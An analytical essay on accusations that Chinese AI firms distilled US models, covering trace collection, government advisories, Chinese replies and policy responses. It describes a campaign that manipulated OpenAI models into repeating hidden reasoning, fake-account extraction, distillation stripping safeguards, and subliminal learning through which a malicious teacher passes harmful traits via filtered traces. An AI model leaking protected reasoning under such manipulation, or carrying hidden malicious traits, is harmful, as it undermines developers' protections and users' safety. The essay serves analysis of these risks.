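MiniMax's campaign accounts for nearly four fifths of the 16 million exchanges, and Anthropic says it targeted coding and tool use. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the other two companies' requests were for reasoning. The exchanges therefore can't all be counted as reasoning traces, and traces could be a small fraction of them.

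DeepSeek's prompts would not have produced Claude's real reasoning traces either. Anthropic says they asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed response, which yields a plausible reconstruction. Such text may be poor training material, like other reasoning written after the answer is known.

Through grading requests, a company can have Claude score its own model's attempts and use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. Hiding traces doesn't prevent this, because the company's model doesn't need to imitate anything Claude wrote.

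Anthropic says it identified the companies from records such as network addresses and request metadata, and traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. Outsiders cannot check those records, although Anthropic says other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms.

### The campaign against OpenAI's hidden traces

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* disclosed the clearest case of an attempt to collect real hidden traces on 30 September. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company first noticed the activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it counted 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that matched the pattern. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the operation.

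The operators manipulated the models into repeating protected reasoning in readable form, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases. Outside researchers reported a similar flaw in August, and OpenAI has since fixed it. The company says other developers' models have the same weakness.

Sixteen thousand prompts is far fewer than 16 million exchanges, but a real trace is much more useful to a distiller than an ordinary reply. If each prompt had produced one usable trace, two days of collection would have yielded 16 times as many as the *s1* researchers used. The episode is also the kind of evidence that Sokhansanj had not seen in July, when he discussed whether hidden traces could be trade secrets.

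OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but says it does not know whether all the activity was connected. It gave no technical evidence for the attribution and told Johnson that it was withholding further details for security reasons.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, describes an experiment on how much reasoning traces help a student model. The company trained copies of one student on either exact traces from a teacher about as strong as GPT-6 Astra or the summaries and final answers that users normally see. The students trained on exact traces generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, adds that the advantage remained after a small amount of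 reinforcement learning.

That seems to conflict with Javaheri and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning closes the gap. But their student models learned from expanded summaries, while OpenAI's apparently learned from unexpanded ones, so OpenAI's comparison may overstate how much hiding the traces protects against distillation. The two studies also differed in subject and in the amount of reinforcement learning.

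### The government's accusations

In a memo on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation. He named no companies (Defense One, 2026). According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), he wrote that the copies do not reproduce the full capabilities of the originals. Later statements made stronger claims about the results.

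In July he named Moonshot, six days after it released its Kimi K3 model. He wrote in a post, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*, that the White House had information that Moonshot "distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3.

The strongest claims appear in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a September 2026 advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The advisory adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic had named. The agencies say the six companies have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

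The advisory covers much more than reasoning. Its entry for DeepSeek lists legal work, creative writing, question answering and agents, and mentions chains of thought only as drafts for writing tasks. MiniMax, by contrast, allegedly extracted reasoning and software engineering skills from several Claude and Gemini models. Stan (2026) reports in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026.

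Some of the advisory's dates cannot be right as written. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and its base model, V3. But V3 first came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least nine of the 12 models are newer than that. Claude 3.7 appeared in February 2025, the Gemini 2.5 previews and Claude Sonnet 4 followed that spring, and Grok 4 arrived in July. Some of the models also fall outside the agencies' own window. OpenAI was testing GPT-5 in August 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. Claude Opus 4.1 came out the same month, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September.

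One fairly innocent explanation is that the agencies meant the whole model families, since DeepSeek kept releasing updates under both names, including a new R1 in May 2025 and V3.2 in December. That would explain the list but not the dates. The agencies might also have listed all the models DeepSeek had access to, whether or not it trained on their outputs.

Either way, the list is weak evidence about the original R1. The only models on it that DeepSeek could have used for the first version are GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps "GPT-4 Mini", none of which wrote long reasoning traces. The list omits OpenAI's o1, the obvious source for anyone who wanted to copy reasoning in late 2024.

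The agencies' argument about money has the same problem. They call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out data acquired through distillation. That figure is for the first V3, and DeepSeek disclosed in the model's technical report that it excluded earlier research and experiments. Adding the price of the data would probably not change it much. At the rate Zhang and colleagues paid for GPT-5.4 mini's replies, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek would cost about $2,600. Replies from a larger model might cost 20 times as much, or $52,000. The big saving would come from not having to develop the teacher model.

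### Replies from the companies and from China

Moonshot had not answered the White House's accusation when Park (2026) wrote about it in July in *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted ‘Covert Industrial Distillation’ of Anthropic’s Fable*.

DeepSeek gave its fullest account of its training data before the accusations, when *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025. It said that V3's base model had learned from ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI models, so the base model might have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. That would explain why V3 sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT. DeepSeek said it had not deliberately added synthetic OpenAI data in the last phase of the base model's training, and told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

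DeepSeek also ran pure reinforcement learning on an Alibaba mathematics model released before o1, and that model learned to reason at length too. Its web data could not have contained o1-style traces, which supports the claim that the method works without them. Other groups' replications of R1's recipe also support this claim.

But this account and the American accusations mostly concern different models. DeepSeek was answering a question about OpenAI's models and the first R1. Its answer did not cover Claude, Gemini or Grok, and could not have covered the models DeepSeek trained afterwards. DeepSeek's account of R1 and Anthropic's account of the 150,000 exchanges could therefore both be true.

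The Chinese government denies the accusations. Its embassy called the April claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce gave the first direct response on Kimi K3 on 27 July, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It said that the US had no actual evidence, and that the accusation was a double standard because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for copying to explain them, and that some Chinese models already lead the world.

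After the September advisory, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry credited the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, and promised countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

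The argument about timing is weaker than it sounds, because fine-tuning on a teacher's outputs is quick and a company can add new outputs late in a model's development. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A student model can't copy a skill its teacher lacks, so the claim that some Chinese models lead the world would be better evidence if it held in areas where no American teacher was stronger.

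### How much distillation explains

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' work. The scale shows that the companies valued the outputs, but not how good their models would have been without them.

Just Security concedes that the gain from any given campaign is hard to measure from outside. Its follow-up article, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), says that the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any particular company. Both articles argue for sanctions, so these concessions carry some weight. After Anthropic's announcement in February, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has trained open language models, argued that distillation matters less to the leading Chinese models than the accusation implied, and that the number of exchanges attributed to DeepSeek was small for a company of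 its size.

The 150,000 exchanges are a small amount of data compared with what is used in pretraining, but not compared with what is used in fine-tuning. If each contained 6,000 tokens, about as many as one of R1's mathematics traces, they would total 900 million tokens, or 0.006% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3's base model. But the final round of supervised fine-tuning for R1 used about 800,000 examples, and 150,000 is nearly a fifth of that. The gains from 1,000 traces in *s1* show that a very small share of the training data can have a large effect.

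Those gains depended on a student model that already knew a lot of mathematics. A company cannot get such a model through an API, so it has to train a large base model itself or start from someone else's. Companies with a good base model can also run reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did, which recovers much of what traces would have taught. Distillation therefore seems unlikely to be the core of such a programme, if "core" means supplying most of the model's ability.

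Distillation could easily save time, though. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, argues that Chinese developers keep the gains from each generation of US models they distil. Teacher models can also provide things that experiments on traces don't measure, such as grades and new tasks for reinforcement learning. Anthropic says some distillers wanted tens of thousands of such tasks. Grades and tasks may be worth more than traces for training coding agents, which requires realistic tasks and a reliable way to mark the results.

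The evidence therefore fits a middle position, that distillation gives capable companies a faster start on particular skills. Only a controlled comparison between two copies of the same model, one trained with the American outputs and one without, could show how much faster. The accused companies could run this comparison, but they have no reason to publish the result. OpenAI's November experiment is the nearest public equivalent, but it compares exact traces with summaries rather than with no American outputs at all.

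### What the lag can show

People on both sides cite how closely Chinese models follow American ones. Just Security puts the average gap since 2023 at about seven months. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), estimates that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about three months behind the best closed models on sale. The two estimates use different methods, so they don't prove that the gap has halved.

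A short lag is consistent with almost any explanation. A company that copies nothing could be three months behind its American rivals because it has fewer chips, while a company that can only copy could be just as far behind because it needs time to collect outputs, train a model and release it. Chinese companies also read American research papers, and US officials say some have used smuggled or rented American chips, which would shorten the lag without any distillation.

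The leading American companies had stopped showing full traces by the summer of 2025, yet a Chinese model was only about three months behind in December 2026. So hiding traces has not kept followers far behind, though the gap might have been even smaller if the traces had stayed public. Some followers may have obtained traces anyway, as the July campaign suggests.

Benchmarks could also make the lag look shorter than it is. Kratsios warned in his memo that distilled models can appear comparable on select benchmarks, according to ASIS International. The concern is reasonable because a distiller can choose prompts that match the skills popular tests measure. A better measure would use tasks that nobody had published before both models were finished.

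A change in the lag would be more informative than its size. If Chinese progress on coding slowed soon after an American company closed a large leak, while progress on other skills continued, distillation would be a likely cause of the earlier coding progress. But new models come out at irregular intervals, and several companies tightened their defences within a few months of one another, so only a large change would stand out.

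### Safeguards that do not carry over

Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards, so dangerous abilities spread without them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the same warning. Neither tested the accused companies' models to support this claim.

Part of the argument is true almost by definition, because many of a hosted model's protections are outside the model. A separate program may check requests for signs of weapons work, and staff may ban accounts or report them. A student model trained on the hosted model's replies does not inherit these protections.

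A student model could learn to refuse harmful requests from the original model's outputs, but a distiller who asks only about programming and mathematics will collect few refusals. Training on such data can weaken the student's existing safety behavior, as Huang and colleagues found on one set of safety questions. Kratsios, quoted by ASIS International, makes the stronger claim that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols". A company could do that, but it wouldn't need distillation.

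The student model's safety depends mostly on whether its developer adds safety training afterwards, as DeepSeek did for R1. If the developer releases the parameters, anyone can train the safeguards away, whether or not the model learned from Claude. Much of the danger Anthropic describes comes from powerful open-weight models in general. Distillation adds to that danger if it makes those models stronger or leads to their earlier release, but how much it contributes is unsettled.

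### Traits passed on through unrelated text

A student model can also pick up traits from its teacher that nobody can see in the training text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it write thousands of lists of numbers. They removed any list that contained anything besides numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training.

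The same thing happened with reasoning traces and a more worrying trait. A teacher model that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code wrote traces for school mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only those that reached the right answer and showed no sign of bad intent. A student trained on these still sometimes gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Filtering by final answer, the standard way to clean traces, would not catch this.

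The effect depends on the teacher and student starting from the same parameters, or nearly the same ones. A short calculation shows why. Let *d* be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let *J* describe how the model's output on some text changes with its parameters. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *Jd*. When the student imitates that output, gradient descent on the squared error moves its parameters in the direction $J^{\top}Jd$. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's original change is

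$$d \cdot J^{\top}Jd = \lVert Jd \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The overlap can't be negative, whatever the text is about, so a small imitation step never moves the student away from the teacher's change and usually moves it closer. If the student started from different parameters, its *J* would differ from the teacher's, and the two would no longer combine into a square.

In the subliminal learning experiments, traits generally did not pass between models from different families. Hidden traits are therefore unlikely to pass from Claude to Kimi this way, because Moonshot trained Kimi from a different initialization. Subliminal learning matters more for routine distillation inside a company, where the teacher and student may share a base model. Visible habits, such as a recurring phrase or a way of setting out an answer, can pass between any two models through ordinary imitation.

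### The objection that everyone does it

The American complaint is about unauthorised access through fake accounts, disguised traffic and attempts to get at hidden text. Nobody in this dispute objects to distillation itself. Anthropic calls it widely used and legitimate, and points out that companies regularly distil their own models into cheaper ones. Kratsios said in July that legitimate distillation plays "a vital role" in open innovation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

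This distinction is real, but it depends more on contracts and deception than on the training method. A company that trains on DeepSeek-R1's published traces has the developer's permission, while one that trains on Claude's replies may be breaking Anthropic's terms of use, even if the resulting data looks much the same. A single accusation can also cover both permitted and prohibited distillation. The models that the agencies accuse Moonshot of distilling include gpt-oss-20b, whose parameters OpenAI released under a permissive licence.

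The Chinese ministry's charge of a double standard has two parts. The first is that American companies also distil Chinese models, but if they distil open-weight models within their licences, that is not equivalent to using thousands of false accounts. The second is harder to dismiss, because American developers trained their own models on text from the internet, often without the authors' permission, as Just Security acknowledges. They are now asking for a kind of protection they did not always give others. This weakens the claim that learning from someone else's published output is theft, though it does not make fraud acceptable.

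### US measures by December 2026

The April memo promised to share information with AI companies, develop best practices with them and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The September advisory recommended that companies look for suspicious patterns across accounts, share what they find and subtly alter their replies to suspected distillers. Sharing has been slow, partly because companies worry that antitrust law forbids it, according to Just Security.

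The main bill on distillation is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which a House committee advanced on 22 April. It would give the government 180 days to identify who is extracting American models, require a public list of those responsible, and let the president freeze their US assets. Officials would also vote on adding them to the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology. The bill was not yet law on 15 November, when Hansen (2026) urged Congress to pass it, arguing in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* that it would allow more time to develop American models safely.

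As of mid-October, the US government had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Z.AI was already on the list under its Chinese name, Zhipu, for allegedly helping China's military. American companies have acted faster than the government. OpenAI says it bans thousands of accounts every week, and sometimes tens of thousands, in connected groups.

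The federal government has taken more action on chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely. The Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the rule in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

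Anthropic and IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) both connect distillation to chip controls, and Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. This argument is only partly convincing, because training computation grows roughly with the number of tokens. Fine-tuning a model like V3 on 10 billion tokens of outputs from American models would take less than 0.1% of the computation used to train its base model. Chip controls can make it harder to build a strong base model or to run reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, but they would do little to stop a company that already has a strong base model from training it on someone else's traces.
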